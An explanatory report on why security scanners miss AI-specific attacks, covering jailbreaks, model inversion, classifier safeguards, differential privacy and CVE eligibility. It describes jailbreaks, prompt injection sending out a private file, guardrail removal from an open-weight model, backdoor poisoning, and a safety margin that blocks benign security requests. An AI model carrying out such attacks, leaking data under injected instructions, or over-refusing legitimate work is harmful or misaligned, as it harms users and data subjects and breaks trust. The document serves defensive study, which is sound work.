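The static analyser might have a rule that every call to `torch.load` must use `weights_only=True`. The bank's code follows that rule and is still vulnerable. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had the same problem. They added the setting after an earlier report of malicious model files, but Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* records that this did not solve the problem with versions of PyTorch before 2.6.0. A dependency checker finds the vulnerability that the code rule misses because somebody has recorded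 the affected versions.

That record appeared on 18 April 2025. A scan the day before would probably have found nothing, although the server would have been just as vulnerable. Upgrading to version 2.6.0 is no longer enough. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (January 2026) describes the memory-corruption flaw in the same safety setting and lists 2.10.0 as the version that fixes it.

How much these flaws matter to the bank depends on where its weights files come from. The bank trained the face classifier itself, but it started the chatbot from a downloaded file, so it has good reason to upgrade before loading another.

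The report has no entry for the chatbot's refusals or for what the classifier reveals about the staff, because no tool tested them. The scanner checked the weights files only for suspicious instructions, but a manager could easily misread "no findings" beside those files as a result about the models themselves.

### Findings that make the attacks easier

Scanning still helps against both attacks, because an attacker often needs an ordinary security failure to get access to the model. For example, if the scoring API requires no login, anyone can get the scores that guide an inversion attack.

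An attacker can do this faster if there is no rate limit. Estimating gradients one pixel at a time takes about 20,000 queries for each small change to the picture. With a limit of 5,000 queries a day, each change would take four days. Newer attacks need far fewer queries, so a limit alone wouldn't stop them. A limit also slows down somebody trying thousands of jailbreaks on the chatbot.

NVISO notes that traditional tests still work for authentication, input validation, output filtering and rate limits. An engineer can test a limit of 5,000 requests by sending 5,001 and checking that the server rejects the last one. A similar test could have caught the coding error that let some text past Anthropic's output classifier.

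The PyTorch flaws could help an attacker even more, because someone who gets the bank to load a malicious weights file may be able to run code on the server and copy the face classifier. They would then have white-box access with no limit on queries. Other failures make inversion unnecessary, since an attacker who finds the staff photographs in insecure cloud storage can download them. nccdavid mentions training data stored this way, and adds that organisations may protect such data less strictly than the original records.

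Scanners don't usually assess how their findings combine. The bank's tools might rate the open API as a moderate risk and the missing rate limit as a low one. NIST warns that several low-risk flaws can create a higher risk in combination, and that rating each one low separately can leave the assessor falsely confident. Together, the bank's two flaws give any outsider what they need to start reconstructing employees' faces. The tools probably wouldn't describe the risk this way, because they have no information about what the model's scores represent.

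### Business-logic flaws

Scanners also miss many flaws in ordinary software. Suppose the bank's website accepts a transfer of −100 and so takes 100 from the other person's account. A dynamic tester may well try a negative amount, but the server replies that the transfer succeeded, as it would for any other. The tool has no rule that transfers must be positive, so it does not flag the transfer. Security specialists call this a business-logic flaw, because the application fails to enforce a business rule.

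*Testing for business logic*, from an archived guide by the software security nonprofit OWASP, states that a vulnerability scanner cannot detect business logic flaws. FireCompass' *Business Logic Testing* claims that the most damaging vulnerabilities in working applications often have no CVE and pass every automated scan. FireCompass sells security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but these flaws are difficult for scanners to detect.

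*Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications* (Pellegrino and Balzarotti) uses an online shop to show why scanners miss logic flaws. A customer who adds the same product to a basket several times is behaving normally, but one who applies the same discount code several times has probably found a flaw. The requests look much alike in both cases, and developers almost never write a formal description of what users should be able to do, so a scanner has little basis for telling them apart.

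Pellegrino and Balzarotti nevertheless built a tool that finds some of these flaws:

1. It reads recorded traffic from customers who use the shop normally, and builds a rough map of the steps they take.
2. It looks for patterns, such as an action that no customer performs twice or a payment page that every customer visits.
3. It generates tests that break those patterns by repeating, skipping or reordering steps, or by mixing values from different sessions.
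4. It runs the tests, and an oracle checks whether the result violates the shop's logic.

Pellegrino and Balzarotti applied their tool to seven shopping-cart applications that millions of online stores used. It found ten serious, previously unreported flaws, five of which let a customer pay less or nothing, so OWASP's "cannot" is too strong. However, they had to choose attack patterns specifically for online shops, so the tool's success depended on people who knew what a shop should not allow.

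Jailbreak testers do something similar when they write a policy and build a judge to apply it. The lack of a ready-made oracle is a problem that AI models share with a lot of other software. The two cases differ more once someone has found the failure. A programmer can trace the negative transfer to a missing check and add it:

```
if amount <= 0:
    raise InvalidTransfer
```

Anyone who reads these lines can see that they stop every negative amount, provided that all transfers pass through them. A model's weights contain no such condition for a programmer to edit.

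### Fuzzing and "LLM vulnerability scanners"

Conventional software testing also uses sampling. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It can find flaws that nobody has described because it doesn't rely on a list of known flaws. Like a jailbreak test, it can't prove that a problem is absent, since the next input might cause a crash.

But a fuzzer usually has a much better oracle. A crash is easy to recognise without a policy or a panel of judges, and developers can often trace it to the instruction that failed. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and use that to look for inputs that reach the rest.

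Code coverage gives almost no such guidance for a language model. The framework performs mostly the same multiplications whether the chatbot is explaining a mortgage or writing a scam message. A few harmless questions could run nearly all of the code that computes answers, so the bank could report almost complete coverage without testing whether the chatbot refuses harmful requests or can be jailbroken.

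Tools called "LLM vulnerability scanners", such as garak, work more like fuzzers than dependency checkers. They send prompts to a model and score its replies, so they test the behaviour that the other tools miss.

Their libraries of known attacks resemble a scanner's database, but calling these tools "scanners" misleads buyers who expect a clean result to mean what it does for software packages. A dependency checker that finds no match has compared every package it could identify with every record it holds, while a prompt test that finds no problem has tried only a tiny part of what customers could type.

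Random variation also makes test results uncertain, because the same prompt may fail once and succeed later. nccdavid notes that inconsistent outputs make it harder to confirm that an attack has worked. Testers can reduce the variation by fixing the random seed or always taking the most likely token. As NVISO points out, the model can still violate its policy under those settings, and the tests would cover only the prompts that someone thought to send.

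The comparison with other software leaves a more limited distinction than "scanners find software flaws and miss AI flaws":

| Problem | What a tool can match | Oracle | Where someone can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated PyTorch | A record of affected versions | Version number | The installed package |
| SQL injection in the bank's code | A general rule | A changed query or unsafe code path | A line of code |
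| Crash found by fuzzing | Nothing needed | The crash | Usually a line of code |
| Negative transfer | Nothing until someone states the rule | The bank's rule for transfers | A line of code |
| Jailbreak | Known prompts only | A usage policy and a judge | No single line or known set of weights |
| Inversion | At most, a type of model or output | Photographs of the people concerned | No single line or known set of weights |

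Matching can find only the first two problems, and sampling can find any of the last four. When one bad input reveals the crash or the negative transfer, a programmer can usually trace the problem to the instructions that caused it and reason about how a repair will affect untried inputs. But a successful jailbreak or inversion provides only an example of what the model has learned, without a readable rule for which other inputs will have the same effect. If the bank retrains the chatbot to refuse one fake fraud message, its testers have to send many more requests to find out what else has changed.

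## How both attacks are mitigated and why no patch removes them

When the bank's programmer adds the missing check on transfers, they can also write a regression test, a short program that repeats an old failure whenever somebody changes the code:

```
def test_negative_transfer():
    with pytest.raises(InvalidTransfer):
        transfer(amount=-100)
```

Testing one amount is enough because the check plainly covers every negative amount. The test only has to confirm that the check still works. Code patches sometimes fail, and PyTorch's developers had to repair the same safety setting twice, but each time they could find the faulty instructions and change them.

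Suppose a jailbreak gets the chatbot to write a fake fraud message in 40% of attempts. The bank retrains the chatbot, sends the same jailbreak 1,000 times and gets two fake messages. That jailbreak's success rate has fallen to about 0.2%, but the bank still doesn't know how often an untried jailbreak would succeed. Most defences against jailbreaks and inversion similarly make an attack less likely to succeed, or make it take more effort, without making it impossible.

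### Further training

The most direct response to a jailbreak is to add it to the training examples, paired with a refusal. Developers also add similar but harmless requests, because otherwise the model might learn to refuse those too.

After each round of training, the developer can rerun every known jailbreak, like regression tests. They can't expect a perfect result, so they have to choose an acceptable failure rate.

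Another option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A prompt can't extract knowledge that a model never acquired and can't work out. The bank's chatbot doesn't need to understand nerve agents, but it does need to be able to write a polite security notice, and writing a scam message takes the same skill.

### Safety classifiers

A developer can retrain a safety classifier without changing the model it protects. Sharma and colleagues used a written list of permitted and prohibited subjects, which they called a constitution, to generate training examples. When a new threat appears, a developer can extend the list, generate more examples and retrain the classifier. The classifier learns only from the examples, so a reviewer can't tell from the list exactly which messages the classifier will block.

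Cunningham and colleagues measured how much harder their later designs were to defeat. They asked testers to find techniques that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique counted as high-risk if it got more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk techniques found | Queries per technique |
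|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |

The new designs roughly doubled the number of queries needed, but two discoveries are weak evidence. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old pair, testers would have found about four techniques on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two-stage system had a similar result, which makes luck a less likely explanation, although its testers worked with different questions and payments. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

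The two-stage design mainly saves money. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the small classifier only refers exchanges for a closer check. Together with other improvements, this design cut computing costs to less than a fifth of those for the single exchange classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses activations that the protected model has already computed:

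$$p_t = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{a}_t + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the probe's scores were averaged over several tokens so that one odd token couldn't cause a whole answer to be flagged. The probe takes almost no compute to run. A disguised request may also be hard to get past it, because the model has to decode the request before it can answer, and the activations may reflect what it decoded.

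The final system runs the probe on every exchange, then combines it with a separate classifier to check the suspicious ones. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to jailbreak it, and none found a technique that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

### The safety margin

Chemical weapons are an easier subject for a classifier than computer security, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and called this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

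Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories: prohibited use, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do in authorised tests; low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign use, such as debugging. The classifiers should block all prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block a large share of low-risk requests and, by mistake, some benign ones.

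A simplified model shows why a margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose every request has a level of harmfulness, serious harm begins at $h$, and the classifier blocks anything that appears to be at or above a lower level, $\tau$. If a jailbreak makes each request look less harmful by an amount $\Delta$, the attacker can get answers up to a real level of

$$\tau + \Delta$$

As long as $\Delta$ is smaller than the margin $h - \tau$, the attacker gets only material from within the margin. For example, with $h = 0.8$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, the attacker reaches 0.7. But real jailbreaks don't shift every request by the same amount. Anthropic acknowledges that a narrow jailbreak can get one seriously harmful request past the classifier, and a margin does little against a disguise that makes an attack look like routine debugging.

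The margin also blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the false positives to frustrate users. If a member of the bank's security team asked Fable 5 to search the bank's own code for flaws, the software might block the request, notify them, and pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

Soon after Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon reported a technique that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The report led to US export controls and a temporary suspension of the model. Anthropic considered the behaviour a borderline case within the safety margin, but trained a new classifier that it reports blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

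Anthropic calculated that figure from uses of one technique, which it had trained the classifier to recognise. The figure doesn't show how often the classifier would stop an attack with a different disguise, so it is closer to a regression test than to a measure of Fable 5's overall robustness. The classifier still fails in a few cases, even against this technique. Anthropic says that in those cases the model may give information, but without enough detail to help an attacker.

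The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. A developer can reduce such errors with better training. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an updated biology classifier that blocks far fewer harmless requests than the one at launch. According to Anthropic, the later Fable 5.1 still has a wide margin for computer security but produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at first.

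The bank would gain little from these classifiers if it built its chatbot on Fable 5. Anthropic lists fraud and scams without malware as outside the classifiers' scope, so the bank would need its own classifier to catch messages faked to look like they came from its fraud department.

### Monitoring and containment

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a pattern spread across many. Anthropic therefore also analyses past use of its models for signs of misuse. The bank could do the same to find a customer who retries a blocked request all night or splits a scam over several conversations. It could then close the account and retrain its safeguards, but it couldn't take back an answer that the customer had already copied.

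Several safeguards together can be much stronger than one. If three safeguards each miss 5% of attacks, and their errors are unrelated, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all three. But if the same disguises work against all three, one in 20 still does. A developer therefore gains most by combining safeguards that miss different attacks.

The bank can also limit what a successful jailbreak achieves. If its back-end API checks who owns an account before returning a record, even a jailbroken chatbot can't look up another customer's balance.

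People who run a published model on their own computers can leave out the developer's classifiers and monitoring. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) removed the guardrails from the open-weight model GLM-5.3, and its refusals fell sharply. Developers cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

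### Giving inversion less to work with

An attacker using model inversion sends only valid requests, but the bank can give less information in reply. If its API rounded scores to one decimal place, the earlier scores of 0.031 and 0.034 would both become 0.0, and the attacker couldn't tell that brightening the picture had helped. The door can work without receiving a score, so the bank could return only "open" or "closed" without affecting the people who use it.

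Coarser outputs slow an attacker down, but label-only attacks can still recover a likeness. Query limits hinder those attacks, but not the warfarin attack, which needs only three queries. Yang and colleagues similarly say that inversion is hard to prevent because attackers often need only limited access. Neither measure affects someone who has copied the weights.

Other defences change what the model learns. Since language models tend to memorise text that appears many times, a developer can remove duplicates from the training data. This works best when the copies are easy to find. If a customer gave the same account number in 40 different conversations with the bank, removing duplicate conversations would leave all 40 copies of the number in the training data. The bank would have to find the number and mask it in every conversation.

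If the chatbot has already leaked a conversation, the bank can delete every copy of it and retrain from the original downloaded model. This removes the conversation completely, provided the downloaded model had never learned it, and is the closest thing here to a patch. But it requires a full round of training and does not protect the other conversations.

Yang and colleagues also list encryption that lets a developer train on data without exposing it. This protects the data from whoever runs the training computers, but the finished model can still reveal what it has learned.

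### Differential privacy

Only differential privacy gives the bank a mathematical guarantee about records it hasn't removed. The idea is to train a model in such a way that any single record has little influence on the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, and let $M$ be a training method that includes some random noise. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

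$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that training on either of the two datasets produces any given kind of model with nearly the same probability. $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the $\varepsilon$ bound fails.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples:

1. They compute a separate gradient for each example, which measures how that example would change the weights.
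2. They shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no example can have an unusually large effect.
3. They add up the gradients and add random noise, scaled to that limit.
4. They use the noisy total to update the weights.

The guarantee limits membership inference directly. An attacker who tests for a record answers "yes" for some models and "no" for others. Let $S$ be the models for which they answer "yes", and let $D$ include the record while $D'$ does not. The left side of the definition is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate:

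$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Suppose an attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, wrongly flagging 10 of every 10,000 people who weren't in the data. With $\varepsilon = 2$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so the attacker can correctly identify at most 0.74% of the people who were in it, or 74 in 10,000, if $\delta$ is negligible. With $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981 and the bound is 298%, which is no constraint because a rate can't exceed 100%.

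The bound holds even against attackers who have the weights and attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also limits reconstruction, because an attack that recovers a record more often when the record was in the training data can be used to test membership. No jailbreak defence provides a comparable bound for a chatbot that answers free-form questions.

An attack can fail even when the guarantee is weak. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues found that even noise too small to give a meaningful guarantee made the exposure of their canaries negligible. With a large $\varepsilon$, the bank would have to rely on such tests, whose results apply only to the attacks it tried.

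The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the bank protects each photograph with $\varepsilon = 2$ and has ten photographs of an employee, the guarantee for her as a person weakens to $\varepsilon = 20$, which is useless. If the bank instead treats all her photographs as one record with $\varepsilon = 2$, the classifier will almost never recognise her and open the door. Suppose the bank has 200 employees, and a model trained without her photographs would label her correctly by luck 0.5% of the time. Recognising her is a kind of membership test, so the chance that the trained model recognises her is at most about 3.7%.

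The chatbot is a better candidate because it needs to learn how customers talk in general and does not need to remember any one of them. Even so, Yang and colleagues note that privacy techniques tend to make models perform worse, and the loss can be large for language models. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The bank's chatbot would probably lose less performance, since the bank could start from an ordinary public model and add noise only while training on its own conversations. That would protect the bank's customers but not the people whose text went into the public model.

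### Whether full robustness is impossible

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, an article in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*, claims to prove it. The argument extends the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev (2025), an earlier preprint of the same work, sets out the proof, which has three main premises:

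- Everything an AI system does is computation, including the work of its guardrails.
- The guardrails form a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.
- A policy prohibits infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a prohibited prompt by adding harmless text.

The proof then considers the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and they can output only finitely many prompts. The statement must therefore be true of some prohibited prompts. Now suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. Somebody could write a program that goes through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that prompt. The only part of this program that grows with $n$ is the number $n$ itself, so its length is about

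$$\log_2 n + \text{constant}$$

For large $n$, this is far less than $n$. A short program would then output a prompt that supposedly has no short program, which is a contradiction. So for any checker, there is a true statement it can't verify. A second version of the theorem covers real models, which only accept prompts up to a certain length.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from the proof in the preprint. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that blocks every prompt is useless, but it has no jailbreaks, so it is a counterexample. A bank that let its customers choose only from ten fixed questions would be nearly as safe.

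The conclusion needs another premise, for example that the system must answer a wide range of requests and can't always recognise the harmful ones. Vassilev argues informally for a similar premise. A historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use, and the wording may not show which of them is asking. This ambiguity, together with the long record of successful attacks, is a better reason to expect jailbreaks than the theorem is.

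Even if the theorem did prove that a jailbreak always exists, it would not show how hard one is to find. Vassilev points out that adding rules makes attackers' work harder, because old prompts may stop working. NIST describes the aim as making new exploits require more resources than attackers have. It recommends constantly searching for new jailbreaks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when a jailbreak succeeds.

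By that standard, the increase from about 53,000 to 113,000 queries per high-risk technique is real progress, although both systems can fail. But attacks may not stay this difficult. Automated search is improving, and once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

The best-known theoretical argument about memorisation is that preventing it can make a model less accurate. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman considered data with many rare kinds of example, some of which appear only once in the training set. A hospital's collection of chest X-rays, for instance, might include a single picture of an unusual condition. The training data doesn't show whether that picture is a one-off or represents a kind of case that will turn up again. If the learning method ignores all such pictures, the model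 will get the later cases wrong. Feldman proved that, for such data, a model has to memorise the labels of rare examples to be as accurate as possible, including some examples that turn out to be useless.

Feldman's argument is therefore about a trade-off, unlike Vassilev's, which is about whether a perfect defence exists. A developer can still protect privacy by accepting lower accuracy on rare cases. Feldman's theorem concerns labels, so it doesn't prove that a model must store an X-ray well enough for someone to reconstruct it. How much accuracy a private model loses depends on how many rare cases matter. Most of the bank's conversations are probably about balances and lost cards, so its chatbot might lose little, while a hospital's model could lose accuracy for the patients whose conditions are hardest to diagnose.

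## Whether jailbreaks and inversion are classed as vulnerabilities

If a jailbreak of the chatbot's language model could get a CVE number, the bank's next scan might list it beside the flaws in Django and PyTorch. Specialists disagree about whether jailbreaks and inversion attacks qualify for CVE numbers, and companies that receive reports of them tend to treat the two kinds of attack differently.

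### The CVE Program's definition

The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign numbers. Many are companies that number flaws in their own products. Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, the definition of a vulnerability covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

Inversion seems to fit the part of the definition about confidentiality. A jailbreak usually leaves the operator's data and service intact, so it would have to fit the part about security policy. The definition does not specify whether a rule about what a chatbot may write is a security policy.

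Some of the detailed rules favour including AI problems. A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and artificial intelligence is one of the rule's examples. It should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a patch doesn't disqualify jailbreaks. If it can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign the number anyway, so that people can identify and discuss the issue.

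Other rules weigh against classing jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. CNAs should not treat behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a target less available. They also should not count the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

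That last rule doesn't mention AI, but a safety classifier fits its description well. Under that rule, a disguised request that gets past a classifier would not be a vulnerability, but the coding error in Anthropic's output classifier could be one. Refusal training fits less well, because it changes how the product itself behaves rather than adding a separate detector.

The bank's face classifier is unlikely to get a CVE number even if model inversion is classed as a vulnerability. CNAs should not assign numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, and the bank built the classifier for its own doors. The classification matters more for a company that sells or publishes such a model.

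### How many vulnerabilities there would be

A CNA gives two problems separate numbers if someone could fix each without fixing the other. If the CNA can't tell, it should assign only one number.

This is usually manageable for code but harder for jailbreaks. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, many of which share techniques, and nobody can work out from the weights whether retraining the model against one would stop the rest. Under the rule for uncertain cases, all 448 might get a single number, and the record would show little more than that people can jailbreak Grok 4.5.

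Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own number. Otherwise, one number covers them all. For the bank's chatbot, the decision would therefore depend on whether anyone can build a secure application around a language model that people can jailbreak.

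### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers belong to applications and frameworks, because that is where engineers can control access, filter outputs and install patches. It divides the CVEs proposed for models into three groups: flaws in the surrounding software, supply chain tampering, and statistical behaviour inherent to models. The last group includes memorising data and responding to adversarial inputs, which NVIDIA does not consider vulnerabilities under the CVE definition.

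NVIDIA compares these attacks to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data one bit at a time through a series of queries. The database runs every query as designed, and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker alter the queries. Similarly, the bank's classifier gives correct scores throughout an inversion attack, so NVIDIA would look for the fault in the API that gave a stranger unlimited access to the scores.

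Before assigning a vulnerability number to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users identify and repair it. NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases.

Whether a jailbroken model performs its intended function depends on how broadly one defines that function. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, among other things, and a jailbroken model fails to do so. If the function is only to combine inputs with weights, a jailbroken model works perfectly, but by that standard most software flaws would not be vulnerabilities either, because a processor also carries out faulty instructions exactly as written.

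MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, CWE, also uses a broader standard. According to its *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, most weaknesses are defined by potentially insecure behaviour, whether that comes from design, code, configuration or, as in machine learning, data.

NVIDIA's argument is stronger when it questions whether a CVE for a model would be useful. It argues that the CVE would only restate that AI models are open to known kinds of attack. FAR.AI's results weaken that claim, since the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on one model and none on two others. But a company that learned its model was easy to jailbreak might have no better version to install. Even if it did, the version number couldn't establish that the model would resist new jailbreaks.

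NVIDIA also lists differential privacy among the measures that engineers must apply at the system level. But differential privacy changes how a model learns, so at least part of the fix for training data leaks is in the model rather than in the application around it.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that someone has deliberately poisoned to add a backdoor. Such a model might, for example, mislabel any picture that contains a hidden trigger. The CVE Program likewise allows CNAs to assign a CVE number when someone has modified a product to make it malicious.

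This exception is hard to reconcile with the argument about normal inference, because a backdoored model also applies its weights as trained. A better reason for the exception is that the poisoned weights are one identifiable file, which users can replace with a clean one. NVIDIA's case therefore depends mainly on whether a CVE record would be useful.

The CVE Program's own AI working group seems to lean toward the same view. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group's draft guidance concentrates on prompt injection and on flaws in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

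### The outcome view

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes the opposing view that the mechanism of an attack matters less than whether it violates a security property. On this view, if a command leaks sensitive data, it makes no difference whether it exploits a database or a language model.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. A vulnerability is the condition that makes an attack possible, and CVE numbers identify vulnerabilities, not the methods used to exploit them. If jailbreaks are exploits, the vulnerability is that the model has learned to refuse only imperfectly, and thousands of jailbreaks may exploit the same vulnerability.

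Four cases show where the two views agree and disagree. In the first, a bank employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a letter, and hidden instructions in the letter make the assistant send a private file to the letter's author.

| Case | What the attack violates | NVIDIA's view | Outcome view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection sends out a private file | Confidentiality of the file | Vulnerability in the application | Vulnerability |
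| Attacker reconstructs a face through an open API | Confidentiality of training data | Vulnerability in the application | Vulnerability |
| Attacker reconstructs a face from published weights | Confidentiality of training data | Normal behaviour of a model | Vulnerability |
| Jailbreak produces a fake fraud message | Usage policy | Application failed to detect or limit the request | Depends on whether the usage policy is a security policy |

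The two views lead to the same conclusion about the private file because the application let the assistant read a stranger's text while it could open private files and send messages. A programmer can remove one of those abilities without changing the model's weights.

Published weights are the hardest case for NVIDIA. If a company publishes the weights of a face classifier, an attacker can run it on their own computer without using the company's software. The company then has no login or query limit to get wrong, yet people in the training data have still lost some privacy.

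Under the outcome view, it is hard to decide how much a model must reveal before the disclosure counts as a leak. The warfarin model improved guesses about a patient's genotype, but almost as much for people outside the study as for those in it. If that breaches confidentiality, any medical model that learns a real link between genes and treatment has a vulnerability, and the developer could remove the vulnerability only by making the model less useful.

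The outcome view doesn't settle whether jailbreaks are vulnerabilities either. The bank could argue that its ban on fake fraud messages is a security policy, since it protects people from an attack. But a criminal could also type the message in a word processor, and nobody would call that a vulnerability in the word processor. Similarly, Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct abusive text. They suggest that AI differs from earlier software in that people expect its developers to do more to prevent harm.

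But if the jailbroken chatbot reveals another customer's balance, the application has a vulnerability under both views, because it should have checked who owned the account before giving the model the record.

Some researchers would avoid the dispute by reporting a wider class of problems. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that many concerns about AI, such as bias, fall outside the accepted definition of a vulnerability. It adds that an issue in a machine-learning model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. A single bad answer from the bank's chatbot might be a rare accident, so a report would need to show how often the problem occurs.

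### What OpenAI excludes

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy, published on 20 November 2025, as matters of model safety, and asks people to report them through other channels. The policy covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, its data or the software it distributes.

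Even for problems within that scope, OpenAI generally assigns numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to those on its own servers. Customers may have to update distributed software themselves, but OpenAI can fix its servers without them. Most people use OpenAI's models through those servers, so a jailbreak would rarely get a number even if the policy didn't exclude jailbreaks by name.

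OpenAI's decision isn't necessarily final, because a supervising body called a Root could in principle reach a different conclusion about a published jailbreak. When somebody has publicly disclosed a possible vulnerability and the responsible CNA has announced in advance that it won't assign a number, the Root must decide whether the problem is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign a number within 72 hours. The rules also say that other CNAs should agree when a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability.

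### What other vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which they took from product lists by the research company Gartner. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the vendors. Only 48 mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities in their policies, and those policies contained 140 mentions of specific kinds of problem. These are some of the counts:

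| Problem named in the policy | Mentions that accept it | Mentions that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

The table has no row for model inversion because Piao and colleagues didn't give it its own code. When they discuss research, they group inversion with model extraction and list inference attacks separately. A policy that accepted inversion reports could therefore appear under extraction, inference or data leakage. All three have more acceptances than exclusions, but "model extraction" mostly means copying a model, so its nine acceptances are poor evidence about inversion.

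These counts are very small. One different vendor decision would have changed the acceptance rate for inference attacks from 80% to 60% or 100%. If vendors were equally willing to accept inference attacks and jailbreaks, and each mention were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large in favour of inference attacks about 8% of the time. The difference between jailbreaks and model extraction is more convincing, since chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time.

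Vendors were most consistent about problems that they defined by their effect, such as a violation of system integrity or access to another customer's data. They accepted 29 of the 32 mentions of such problems. Most of the vendors that address the subject seem to follow something close to the outcome view. A researcher who used a jailbreak to read another customer's records would therefore do better to report unauthorised access to data than a jailbreak.

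A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover these attacks. The company behind Cursor, a programming tool, had no AI provisions in its policy but fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

### Why vendors treat the two attacks differently

Google told security researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Piao and colleagues found that vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI problems of any kind. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five mentioned results that nobody could reproduce reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

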